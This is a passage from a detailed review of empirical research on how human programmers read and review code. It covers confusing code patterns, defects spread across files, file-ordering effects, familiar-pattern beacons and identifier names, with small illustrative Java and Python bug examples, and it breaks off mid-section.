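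Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, combined EEG with eye tracking to measure brain activity when a reader first looks at an atom. The 24 participants each read 72 short Java snippets adapted from Langhout and Aniche's, half of which contained an atom. They had up to 30 seconds per snippet to work out the final value of a variable. They then chose from a list containing the right value, one or two values that typical misreadings would produce, and "I don't know".

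Participants chose the right value for 88% of the clean snippets and 70% of the confusing ones. They spent only a second longer on the confusing code (12.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.2) and rated 82% of it easy, compared with 86% of the clean code. Readers did slow down, as Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggested they might when code is complex, but not by enough to prevent the extra mistakes. Participants got the answer wrong in 30% of the trials with confusing code but did not rate the code easy in only 18%, so in at least 12% of those trials they got the answer wrong and still rated the snippet easy.

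The researchers used an eye tracker to record when each participant first looked at the critical lines, and aligned the EEG recordings to that moment. Confusing code produced a stronger positive signal towards the front of the head between 390 and 660 milliseconds later. Psychologists have seen a similar signal when people read an unexpected but plausible word, as in "he bought her a pearl necklace for her collection", where most readers expect "birthday". Bergum and colleagues suggest that the reader searches long-term memory for the applicable rule and then updates a mental picture of what the program is doing.

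If that explanation is right, the signal should appear only when the reader resolves the uncertainty. The study did not test this, so the recordings can't yet show whether a reader has worked out a tricky line or misread it. The participants also didn't have to judge whether a program was correct. According to Neuroscience News' *Reading Confusing Code Triggers Linguistic Correction Brain Waves*, Sven Apel, one of the researchers, hopes to study faulty code in future work. That article calls the participants professional programmers, but the study required only a degree in computing or a related field and basic programming experience, and 14 of the 24 were under 26.

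### From predicting output to finding bugs

Most of these experiments asked people to predict what a program would print. A wrong prediction shows a false belief about the code, which in a review can lead someone to approve buggy code or reject correct code. For example, a reviewer might think that `++a || ++b` always adds 1 to both variables. If the programmer intended that, the code is wrong and the reviewer will approve it. If the programmer wanted `b` to increase only when `a` has reached 0, the code is correct and the reviewer will raise a false alarm. Output prediction counts both as the same error, so its error rates don't estimate how often reviewers approve buggy code.

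The first case is more worrying, because the author's misreading may have caused the bug. An author and a reviewer who share a mistaken idea of how the language works will agree that the code is fine. A test works better than reading here, because anyone who runs the code and checks `b` will see that it is still 5, whatever they believe about "or". However, removing every atom from a program does not help with a missing requirement, such as the 400-year rule in the leap-year function.

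Bergum and colleagues cite a serious bug in Apple's iOS, where indentation that did not match the control flow was involved in leaving secure network connections vulnerable. It is harder to establish how often such defects occur. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found that small confusing patterns, or atoms, appeared on average once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects, and that they correlated strongly with bug-fixing changes.

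However, a later paper, *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* (Shi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024), examined 76,610 pull requests from six Java projects and found no conclusive difference between bug fixes and other changes. Bug fixes removed atoms more often, but they also added them more often. The researchers note that the C and C++ analysis looked only at atoms that programmers removed. They also describe an earlier study by Pinheiro and colleagues, who inspected 77 atoms that programmers had removed while fixing or improving code. Only nine were related to the reason for the change.

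Differences between the languages may explain part of the disagreement. Two of the five patterns with the largest effects in C depend on the preprocessor, which rewrites code before compilation and which Java lacks. Java's compiler also rejects some conversions that C performs silently. Even so, the Java results are good evidence against treating every atom as a likely bug. They are weaker evidence on whether atoms help bugs get past reviewers, because a project's history of fixes contains only the bugs that somebody eventually found. Shi's team reports that Bogachenkova and colleagues found little connection between atoms and expressions of confusion in review comments. This is not very reassuring either, because reviewers who don't realize they have misread a line won't express confusion about it.

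The 2024 team has since designed an experiment closer to code review. In *How Does Experience Influence Developer Perceptions of Atoms of Confusion?*, Shi, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) propose giving developers eight Java tasks, four with an atom and four without. Participants will have to identify a planted defect in each program and then rank three possible repairs. The paper is a registered report, a plan published before data collection, and no results appear to be public as of October 2026. The researchers plan to analyse how long participants take, which repair they prefer, and whether experience changes either. They do not list the share of defects found among their main outcomes, and participants, unlike most reviewers, will know that there is a defect to find.

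## Length, scatter and order: defects missed in large changes

A reviewer can read every line of a change correctly and still approve a bug, because the lines may be wrong only in combination. A delocalised defect is one that a reader can recognise only by combining information from separate places in the code. These three Python files from an imaginary shop contain one (the lines that connect the files are left out):

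```python
# billing.py
def price_after(price, discount):
    return price * (100 - discount) / 100

# members.py
def member_discount(years):
    if years >= 5:
        return 0.25
    return 0.1

# shop.py
total = price_after(80, member_discount(6))
```

The `price_after` function in `billing.py` takes the discount as a percentage, so `price_after(80, 25)` returns 60. The function in `members.py` returns the discount as a fraction, such as 0.25 for a quarter off. When `shop.py` passes that fraction to `price_after`, the calculation becomes 80 × 99.75 / 100, and a customer who should pay 60 pays 79.80.

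Each file makes sense on its own, and a programmer could fix the bug by changing any one of them. To notice it, a reviewer has to keep in mind at once that one function expects a percentage, the other returns a fraction, and nothing converts between them. That is easy with a dozen lines on one screen. In a change of 20 files, the reviewer might read `billing.py` fifteen minutes before `shop.py`, and by then remember only that it applies a discount. If the change leaves `billing.py` alone, the review tool may not show it at all. Only a test that checks the final total exposes the mismatch, because each function returns what its author intended when tested separately.

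People who call code verbose may be complaining about any of three problems. The code may have more lines to read, which leaves less time for each. It may repeat itself, so that readers start to skim. Or it may put related facts further apart, as a longer version of the shop program would. These problems have different remedies, so distinguishing them matters more as language models write more of the code that people review. Deleting repetitive lines, for example, does little good if the problem is that two related facts are in different files.

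### Small and large changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked developers to review one small change and two large ones, all from the text editor jEdit. The large changes already contained a few defects, and the researchers added more to bring the total to 22. Of the 50 people who finished all three reviews, 46 were professionals and none had ever contributed to jEdit.

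| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Average review time | 8.5 min | 23.9 min | 26.9 min |
| Share of all defects found | 59% of 3 | 35% of 9 | 35% of 10 |
| Share of delocalised defects found | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |
| Share of other defects found | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |

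The defects varied in difficulty, so the overall rates are not a fair comparison. For a closer match, the researchers planted the same kind of mistake, a call with two arguments in the wrong order, in both the small change and large change A. In the small change, a function for moving a table column expects the old position and then the new one, but the call passes the new position first. Reviewers spotted this swap in 38 of 50 reviews (76%). They spotted the two swaps in large change A in 19 and 16 of 50 reviews (38% and 32%). The difference is a large effect by the usual statistical standards.

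Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have contributed, but probably not much, because reviewers found the swaps about as often when change A came last as when it came second. The large changes were also more complicated, which is a more serious problem because the experiment did not separate size from complexity. Change A had twice as many lines as change B, while B had more branches, and reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. Comparing two changes with different defects can't show whether size or complexity caused the misses, but the result gives little support to the idea that line count alone determines how much a reviewer misses.

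Reviewers also read the large changes much faster. They averaged about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 3 on change A and 7 on change B, although the first figure includes time spent getting used to the tool. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers missed more because they were mentally overloaded or because they put in less effort per line. If the cause was less effort, a less hurried reviewer might recover some of the loss without any change to the code.

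### Memory for scattered facts

If delocalised defects are hard to find because the reader has to remember several facts, people with better working memory should find more of them. Baum and colleagues tested this with 45 of their participants. To measure working memory, they had participants memorise a series of letters, solving a sum after each one, and then recall the letters. Participants with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects (rank correlation 0.24), but not more of the other defects (−0.01).

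The memory explanation predicts this contrast between the two kinds of defect, but the relationship is modest. A high memory score seemed to make success possible without guaranteeing it. Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly with the number of delocalised defects found, at 0.44, and people who reviewed code more often also did better. The participants' memory scores were high, with a median of 45 out of 50, which may have hidden part of the effect. However, the performance of people with lower scores did not drop reliably more between the small and large changes. Limited memory therefore helps to explain who finds delocalised defects, but the experiment did not show that it causes the general decline in large changes.

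The breakdown of defects in the table also hints that distance makes defects harder to find. In the small change, where both halves of the swap were within 31 lines, reviewers found the delocalised defect more often than the other two. Across the two large changes, they found 27% of the delocalised defects and 38% of the rest. So a defect that takes two facts to spot isn't necessarily hard to find, but detection fell more steeply for this kind when the change was large. The comparison rests on only six delocalised defects, and nobody tested the effect of distance directly by moving the parts of the same defect closer together or further apart while leaving the rest of the change alone.

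### Files at the end of the list

Review tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's position affects the chance of finding a bug in it. The researchers gave 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, a change with five Java files of 44 to 63 lines. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. They didn't tell anyone that there were bugs.

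One defect was in a condition. A comment promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked for levels *above* 2, so customers at level 2 got nothing. The other was in a list of shipping costs:

```java
case "Mexico":
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 1.35;
    break;
case "UK":
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 1.27;
default:
    shippingCost = shippingCost * 2;
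```

In Java, `break` ends a case. Without one after the UK line, the program continues into the default case and also doubles the cost.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount condition is statistically significant. The difference for the missing `break` is in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Fregnan and colleagues describe the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect in the last file. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) restate it as developers being 64% less likely to find defects there. This is an overstatement because the probability of finding the defect, as opposed to the odds, fell by about 40%, and the figure applies to only one of the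 two defects.

Neither defect required the reader to connect different files, and the researchers kept links between distant files to a minimum, so the experiment shows an effect of length that does not depend on facts being scattered across files. The most likely cause is that reviewers gave later files less attention. The first file was on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes, and the last for 6.1. Most reviewers were unaware of any effect; 73% said that position had made no difference to whether they found the discount bug, and 76% said the same of the missing `break`. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, however, 64% of 1,355 developers were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs.

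The effect is harder to detect in real projects. Fregnan and colleagues analysed pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files appearing later in a pull request received fewer review comments, even after allowing for the size of each file's changes and whether it was a test file. Comments are a sign of attention, but they don't show that reviewers caught bugs.

In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), Rahman, Codabux and Roy tried to measure missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmers' notes. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% for those listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth, but the correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02. Alphabetical order also tends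 to put certain kinds of file last, particularly tests, so some of this small difference may come from the kind of file rather than its position.

The same data suggest that small changes are not safer. The missed-bug rate was above 60% for files in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in pull requests of ten files, and over 59% in pull requests of more than 20. The low rate at ten files has no obvious explanation. The measure labels more than half of all files as buggy, so it is probably picking up a lot of ordinary maintenance, and a frequently edited file has more chances to appear in the next fix. The jEdit experiment is better evidence about size, because the researchers knew where the defects were.

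The experiments by Baum and colleagues and by Fregnan and colleagues provide no direct evidence that repetitive boilerplate dulls attention, though it is reasonable to suspect that it does. Neither team varied repetition separately from length. The shipping list is repetitive, and a tired reader could easily assume that each case ends like the one before. But participants found the missing `break` about as often overall as the faulty condition (50 and 52 of 106), and the experiment didn't include a less repetitive version for comparison.

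### Splitting and reordering a change

Splitting large changes is common advice. Programmers often mix unrelated work in one pull request, such as tidying up old code while adding a feature, and a reviewer then has to work out which edits belong together.

Yida Tao and Sunghun Kim tested an automatic method for separating such changes in 2015. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports that students in that study did better on review-related tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long. Di Biase's team regarded that evaluation as preliminary and ran a controlled experiment with 28 people: 12 developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. Everyone first practised by adding three features to a small Java version of Pac-Man. Half then reviewed a single pull request that combined a restructuring of the code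 with a new feature, while the other half reviewed the same work as two pull requests.

Participants with the split version raised fewer false alarms and looked up more of the surrounding code, but they did not find more defects or understand the purpose of the changes any better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from splitting. Both groups also reviewed the same total amount of code in one sitting, so the experiment did not test whether splitting a large change helps when colleagues review the pieces on different days and can rest in between.

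Splitting can also make a delocalised defect harder to see. If one pull request contained `members.py` and another contained `shop.py`, each reviewer could approve a change that looked reasonable on its own. Separating unrelated work avoids this problem, but cutting a change into equal pieces to meet a line limit does not.

Another option is to keep the change whole and show its parts in a better order. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli object that alphabetical lists leave reviewers to work out the connections. They propose, among other rules, placing related parts next to each other and giving readers information before they need it. For the shop program, a tool could show the two functions immediately before the line that uses both.

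Baum and colleagues tested these rules in the jEdit experiment by giving participants the two large changes in different orders. The most realistic comparison kept each file's parts together and involved 18 people. The median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour with the best order according to the theory and 5.5 with the worst, but results varied so much between people that the gap could easily be chance. In a second comparison, which allowed parts of different files to mix, the better order had a higher median but a slightly lower mean. The researchers wanted at least 60 participants but got 50, so it remains unclear whether a better order helps reviewers find defects. When asked which order was more complicated, 26 people chose the worse one and 13 the better one, which suggests that order affects how hard a review feels.

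### Telling reviewers how to read

A team can give reviewers a procedure instead of rearranging the code. Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood tried this for delocalised defects in the early 2000s. They argued that such defects had become more common with object-oriented programming, in which several classes often share one piece of work. According to Baum and colleagues, the three designed a systematic reading technique and tested it in a series of experiments, but found no significant effect on the share of defects that reviewers caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues later measured defects found per hour and did find a benefit. The technique may therefore save time without making reviews more thorough.

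Researchers later tested checklists, a simpler kind of guidance, by giving the three jEdit changes to 70 Java developers at an outsourcing company in India. They analysed the results for 67. One group reviewed without help, and another had an 18-item checklist. A third used a guided version of the checklist that went through the change class by class and method by method, highlighted the relevant code, and required reviewers to tick off each item before continuing.

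Participants found only 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in large change A and 2.4% in large change B. Most had little or no experience of code review, and on average they correctly answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions about the large changes. Scores that low left little room for differences between the groups to appear. The plain checklist was associated with slightly faster detection and lower reported mental load in change B, the hardest of the three. The guided version seemed to help with the small change, but that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as stress and time spent. In change A it was associated with fewer defects found, and its users took about half an hour longer over the whole experiment.

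Reviewers who reported a higher mental load found more defects in the small change, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that inexperienced reviewers have to work hard to find anything, so making a review feel easier may not make it better. Step-by-step guidance is also particularly weak at catching delocalised defects. A reviewer who checked each method of the shop program in turn could complete every step and still miss the mistake, because it lies in how the methods fit together.

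Guidance also affects which parts of the code people examine. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. In some reviews, the developers started from a list of comments written by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues on the list and concentrated on the locations it identified. They reported a larger number of minor issues than developers who started from scratch, but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

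## Familiar patterns and what happens when code departs from them

A checklist tells reviewers where to look. Experienced programmers also decide this for themselves, by recognising code of a kind they have read many times before. Take this Java function:

```java
int largest(int[] a) {
    int max = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < a.length; i++) {
        if (a[i] > max) {
            max = a[i];
        }
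    }
    return max;
}
```

The code returns the largest number in the array `a`, whose positions are numbered from 0. Most programmers will see that without working through an example, because they know this kind of loop. This shortcut saves time and is safe as long as the code does exactly what the familiar pattern suggests.

### Guessing and confirming

Ruven Brooks's 1983 theory of beacons built on an essay he had written five years earlier. Brooks thought that someone who takes a long time over a piece of code is having trouble finding the right hypothesis about what it does. In Wyrich's account of the 1983 theory, readers form their first hypothesis as soon as they learn anything about the program, and the quality of that hypothesis depends on their skill and on how well they know the kind of problem the program solves.

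In the function above, the name `largest` alone suggests a hypothesis. The reader expects a variable that holds the biggest value so far, a loop, a comparison and an update. All four are there, so the hypothesis seems confirmed. But the reader may not yet have checked where the loop starts and stops.

Readers can test a hypothesis more strictly than this. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) lists three methods from earlier research: tracing the code, running it, and searching for other beacons that contradict the hypothesis. The team watched 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its original source code, retrace a recent project. They began with an overview, scanned the parts that looked promising, and read closely or ran the code only to answer specific questions. For example, a reverse engineer who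 saw a call for a secure random number next to several bit-shifting operations might assume that the function performs encryption and move on. Reverse engineers are often looking for flaws, so they have more reason than most reviewers to doubt a first impression.

### Wiedenbeck's true and false beacons

In the 1980s, Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers pick out certain lines when they read code. She had experienced programmers and novices study a short sorting program and then write down what they remembered. The beacon was the group of lines that swaps two elements, which experienced programmers associate with sorting. The experienced programmers recalled those lines far better than the rest of the program, and novices did not show the same advantage. This is good evidence that experienced readers treat the swap as special, but weaker evidence that they read it carefully, since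 someone who knows how a swap normally looks can write it down without having read it closely.

Wiedenbeck reported four later experiments in *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension* (1991). The *Extended Online Appendix* to a review of research on programmers' mental pictures of code summarises them. In the first three, novices and advanced programmers described what a program did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. Wiedenbeck disguised the beacons in some programs, wrote others in an untypical way, and put a false beacon in others. The false beacons tended to mislead readers about what the program did.

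This example, which is not one of hers, shows how that could happen:

```java
int i = 0;
int j = a.length - 1;
while (i < j) {
    int t = a[i];
    a[i] = a[j];
    a[j] = t;
    i++;
    j--;
}
```

The code reverses the array without comparing its elements with each other. The first three lines inside the loop swap two elements, so a reader who stops there may mistake the code for a sort.

In the fourth experiment, participants saw either a correct program or one of three versions with lines missing. They described what the program did and, if they thought it was wrong, explained why. Across the four experiments, beacons reduced how much people had to study and mentally simulate a program to understand it, and advanced programmers relied on them more than novices did. A reviewer who simulates less of the code also has fewer chances to notice a mistake. However, mistaking a reversal for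 a sort is a much bigger error than missing one wrong character, and a reviewer usually knows what the code is supposed to do. The false-beacon result shows that a familiar line can mislead readers about what a program does despite the rest of the code, but not how often this leads reviewers to approve a bug.

### Filling in the missing line

Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, argued that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge. Programming plans are stock fragments for common jobs, such as keeping a running total. Rules of discourse are conventions for combining those fragments, including the expectation that a function does what its name suggests. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, trace this idea to schema theory, which holds that people understand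 something new by matching it to patterns stored from experience.

To test this, the Yale researchers removed a line from a program and asked people to fill it in. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, give the results for one pair of programs. Both read numbers until they reach 99999, which marks the end of the input, and then print the average of the numbers before it. Here is the conventional program, translated from Pascal into Python:

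```python
total = 0
count = ____
while True:
    num = int(input())
    if num != 99999:
        total = total + num
        count = count + 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
print(total / count)
```

The missing value is 0. The unconventional program adds the end marker to the total like any other number, and makes up for this by starting the total at −99999:

```python
total = -99999
count = ____
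while True:
    num = int(input())
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
print(total / count)
```

Suppose the input is 10, 20 and the end marker 99999. The loop computes the correct total, 30, but it also counts the end marker, so `count` goes up three times for two numbers and has to start at −1. If it starts at 0, as counters usually do, the program divides 30 by 3 and prints an average of 10 instead of 15.

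| | Conventional program | Unconventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 44 |
| Correct answers | 37 (79%) | 3 (7%) |
| Average time for a correct answer | 2.26 min | 3.98 min |

(One sentence in the paper has the two programs the wrong way round, but the counts and the statistical test agree with each other.)

The 41 people who got the unconventional program wrong took 2.42 minutes on average, hardly longer than those who got the conventional one right. Only three people answered the unconventional program correctly, so their average time is not reliable. Even so, the times suggest that most participants did not realise the unconventional code needed more care. The paper doesn't list the wrong answers, but 0 is the obvious candidate. Anyone who would write 0 in the gap would probably also accept it in a finished program and so approve a bug.

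Soloway and colleagues point out that standard measures predict the opposite result. The unconventional program has fewer lines, less nesting, and a lower score on a metric that counts operators and operands. Cyclomatic complexity is also lower for the unconventional Pascal program, at 2 compared with 3 for the conventional one. A measure that only counts features of the code cannot detect that starting a total at −99999 is bizarre.

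The participants were students who had reached at least the end of their second semester of programming, so "advanced" is relative here. The researchers didn't tell them what the programs were for, whereas a reviewer usually has a description. Few programmers would write the second program in practice, so the drop from 79% to 7% reflects an extreme case. A milder departure from convention should cause a much smaller drop.

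In the 1984 paper, experienced programmers benefited from code that followed the conventions but were as slow as novices when programs broke them. Davies later asked novices, intermediates and experts to choose the fragment that completed a program. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, experts used both plans and rules of discourse, intermediates used plans but found them harder to access, and novices used neither. Part of an experienced reviewer's advantage therefore depends on the code following conventions.

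Programmers also differ in what they consider the usual way to write code. The same appendix describes a 1987 experiment in which Vessey asked experts and novices to reproduce programs and write their own routines. She found great variation in how they organised their knowledge, and little sign of shared standard scripts. Code that one reviewer finds natural may seem odd to another, particularly if they learned to program in different languages.

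### A brain scan of recognition

If beacons spare readers some work, the difference might be visible in their brain activity. In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) used fMRI to scan 11 programmers as they read short Java functions. Some functions had names that showed how a variable was used but not what it meant, such as `result` in place of `reversedWord`, so participants had to work out what the function did from its individual statements. Participants had studied other functions in a training session beforehand. In the scanner, they decided whether each function did the same thing as one they had seen in training.

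Brain activity was lower for the functions with familiar cues in every area the researchers compared. Siegmund and colleagues conclude that beacons make comprehension easier. However, that comparison doesn't separate the effect of beacons from the effect of having studied the code before. The same experiment included a better test, in which the familiar functions came in four versions, with meaningful or scrambled names and a tidy or disrupted layout. Neither the names nor the layout had a clear effect.

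Eleven people are too few to rule out a benefit from beacons, and the versions "without beacons" still contained many clues. In the published example, the researchers scrambled the function's name and its counter but left `sum` and `average` readable. They also left intact the loop that adds up the array and divides by the number of elements, which an experienced reader could recognise as a beacon. In a pilot study, students said they had used their knowledge of the functions whether or not the beacons were present. The scans support the claim that people read familiar code with less effort, but they don't show which features make it familiar. Because no one was looking for bugs, they also don't show whether the reduced effort lowers accuracy.

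### Odd code that works and ordinary code that doesn't

For a reviewer, these findings point to two opposite risks. The first comes from unidiomatic code, meaning code that does a common job in an uncommon way. This correct replacement for the body of `largest` starts at the end of the array:

```java
int max = a[a.length - 1];
int left = a.length - 1;
while (left > 0) {
    left = left - 1;
    if (a[left] > max) {
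        max = a[left];
    }
}
return max;
```

The loop does check `a[0]`, but most readers will have to trace it to be sure. With three elements, `left` starts at 2. The loop lowers it to 1 and checks `a[1]`, then lowers it to 0 and checks `a[0]`, then stops. A hurried reviewer might object to this correct code, or give up on the logic and run a few tests.

The second risk comes from idiomatic code with one detail changed. Suppose the loop in the original function began like this:

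```java
for (int i = 1; i < a.length - 1; i++) {
```

The last position in the array is `a.length - 1`, and the loop now stops just before it. The function still returns 9 for the numbers 3, 9 and 4, but it returns 4 for 3, 4 and 9. In an array of ten different numbers in random order, the largest comes last only one time in ten, so a few casual tests could easily miss the bug. The code still contains everything the reader expected to see, and even the altered condition looks familiar, because `i <= a.length - 1` would be correct here and `i < a.length - 1` is correct in a loop that compares each element with the next.

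One inference from Wiedenbeck's results is that experienced reviewers may be more exposed to this second risk, because they rely more on beacons. But experience also teaches people to look at loop boundaries, and none of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

Familiar patterns look more helpful in the few studies that asked people to find bugs. In a 1990 experiment described in the *Extended Online Appendix*, Davies compared programmers who had similar programming experience, only some of whom had experience of program design. Some bugs affected a standard plan, some affected the control flow, and others affected neither. When the researchers highlighted the plans, programmers with design experience used those cues to find the plan-related bugs. Someone who knows a pattern well is also better able to see that part of it is wrong, if something prompts them to check.

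In Gilmore's model, as Wyrich describes it, people find a bug by noticing a mismatch between their picture of the program and their picture of the problem. Gilmore found that programmers noticed bugs deep in a program's structure more easily than shallow ones. He took this as a sign that they detect bugs while they are still working out the code, rather than by checking a finished understanding afterwards. If he is right, a reader who recognises `largest` at a glance and moves on skips the work that would have exposed the boundary error.

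Earlier evidence is consistent with both risks but doesn't show how large they are. Readers had trouble with the loops with unusual bounds that Feitelson described, and in the experiment on file order, many missed small errors in otherwise ordinary code. But neither experiment compared the same bug in familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same program. Gilmore and Green came closer to that comparison in 1988, when they gave experts faulty programs laid out to highlight either the plans or the control flow. Because the experts had been asked to locate bugs, the results can't show how often a reviewer without that warning would approve the code.

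An author can sometimes avoid boundary mistakes by choosing an idiom that doesn't require writing the boundary. Java allows the loop to be written as `for (int x : a)`, which goes through every element of the array without using an index. A reviewer can skim that line with much less risk because the author didn't have to write a stopping condition.

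## Names and comments that readers believe over the code

Most programmers guess what the function `largest` does from its name, before they reach the loop. Java and Python use the names of variables and functions only as labels, and they ignore comments. A programmer could replace each of those names with a letter and delete every comment, and the program would behave the same. So ordinary tests don't fail when a name or comment is false, and it is up to whoever reads the code to notice.

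### Full words and the speed of finding a bug

A good name gives readers something to check the code against. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, illustrate this with a faulty login function. Here is a slightly adapted version, first with letters for names:

```python
def v(u, p):
    a = db.u()
    b = db.p()
    return u == a and p == a
```

And with words:

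```python
def login(username, password):
    stored_username = db.username()
    stored_password = db.password()
    return username == stored_username and password == stored_username
```

Both versions compare the password with the stored username, so anyone who types the username twice gets in. In the second version, `password == stored_username` looks wrong straight away, but in the first, the reader has to look up what `a` holds before `p == a` looks suspicious.

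Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional C# developers to find defects in 15-line functions. Each developer first searched three functions for a logical defect. One function used full words as names, one used abbreviations and one used single letters. The developers then searched three more functions for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. They pressed the space bar to stop the clock when they found a defect, then described and corrected it.

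Developers found an average of 0.78 logical defects a minute when names were full words, compared with 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for single letters. Full words made them about 19% faster. Naming style made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, which a reader can spot without understanding the program.

The 19% is a difference in speed, not in how many defects people missed. The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't found a defect after three attempts, so everyone in the analysis eventually succeeded. The median time was 1 minute 24 seconds with words and about 1 minute 40 seconds with the other two styles. Every function began with a comment explaining its purpose, and in the harder versions the comment also gave the meaning of each abbreviation or letter. The gap might have been wider without those definitions.

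In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones. They gave 88 Java developers programs of 27 lines. One program should turn `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`, but it makes the first letter of each later word lower case and so produces `textinnotation`. The faulty line calls a function named `lowercase` in one version and `lowercaseFirstLetter` in the other.

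Developers found such defects about 14% faster with the descriptive names. They also changed reading direction less often and spent more time on the lines before the defect. The benefit was clear only among the more experienced developers. Schankin and colleagues also excluded people who failed three times, so this is another result about speed.

### Experiments in which abbreviations did no harm

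Other researchers found that using full words instead of abbreviations made no overall difference to how long people took to repair faults or how well they repaired them. For *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments with 100 participants in total, from undergraduates to new employees of software companies. Participants had to find and repair faults in code whose names were either all abbreviated or all full words.

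Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, in *Meaningful Identifier Names*, studied single-letter names, which are common in real projects. Their controlled experiments found no difference in comprehension, according to *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021), a summary on the software research website It Will Never Work in Theory. The summary also describes the 19% effect as small and concludes that the issue is probably "not worth worrying about".

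The kind of abbreviation may explain part of the disagreement. Hofmeister and colleagues mostly shortened words to their first three consonants, so `request` became `rqs`. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dawn Lawrie and colleagues, which shortened `isPrimeNumber` to `isPriNum` and found that abbreviations performed closer to full words. Most programmers can guess what `isPriNum` means, but few could guess `rqs`.

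Readers may also adapt to abbreviated names. Scanniello's team watched six professional developers fix faults and noticed that they worked more methodically when the names were abbreviated. They looked at more of the surrounding code and only occasionally worked out what an abbreviation stood for. When a name is uninformative, readers at least have to look at what the code does.

Names that are easy to mix up may also cause mistakes. In *Would a Rose by any Other Name Smell as Sweet?*, Al Madi and Zang had 43 students debug programs with either similar names, such as `i` and `j`, or distinct ones, such as `row` and `column`. They found no significant difference in success or time, but the groups were small. In a pilot with 12 students, the success rate was 33% for the `i` and `j` program and 66% for the `row` and `column` version, but even a gap that large could have been chance.

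It is also hard to say in advance what a good name would be. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave programmers code with meaningless variable names and asked them for better ones. As in the study they were reproducing, two developers were unlikely to choose the same name for the same variable. Asking people for longer, more detailed names did not produce better ones. Names improved when the researchers taught people to decide which concepts a name should contain, pick a word for each, and combine the words. The experiments didn't test whether the improved names helped anyone find bugs faster. They suggest, though, how a careful author can mislead a careful reader, since the two may use different words for the same idea.

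### Real names that were worse than letters

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson cite Gellenbeck and Cook's finding that meaningful names for both procedures and variables act as beacons. Avidan and Feitelson's own experiment shows what can happen when such cues mislead readers, although they had not planned to study this.

Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from popular open-source libraries. They hid each method's name and comments. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others began with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and saw the original names later, in two stages.

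For three of the methods, the original names clearly helped. Developers who had them took 2 to 7 minutes to understand a method that searches a text for several phrases, while those who began with letters took 12.5 to 22. Another method reverses part of an array and stops just before a given end position. All six developers who began with letters overlooked that detail until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`, even though the code contained a `- 1`. One of them said, "from the start I saw the -1 but did not treat it right". The precise name drew their attention to the sort of boundary that readers tend to skim in a familiar loop.

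The other three methods turned out to have poor names. One of them takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces each occurrence of the first character in `searchChars` with the first character in `replaceChars`, the second with the second, and so on. Three of the four developers who had the original names at first assumed that it replaced one whole string with another. One corrected himself after reading further, and the other two kept the wrong answer. Every developer who began with letters instead of names got it right.

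The two interpretations can be hard to tell apart by testing, as these examples show:

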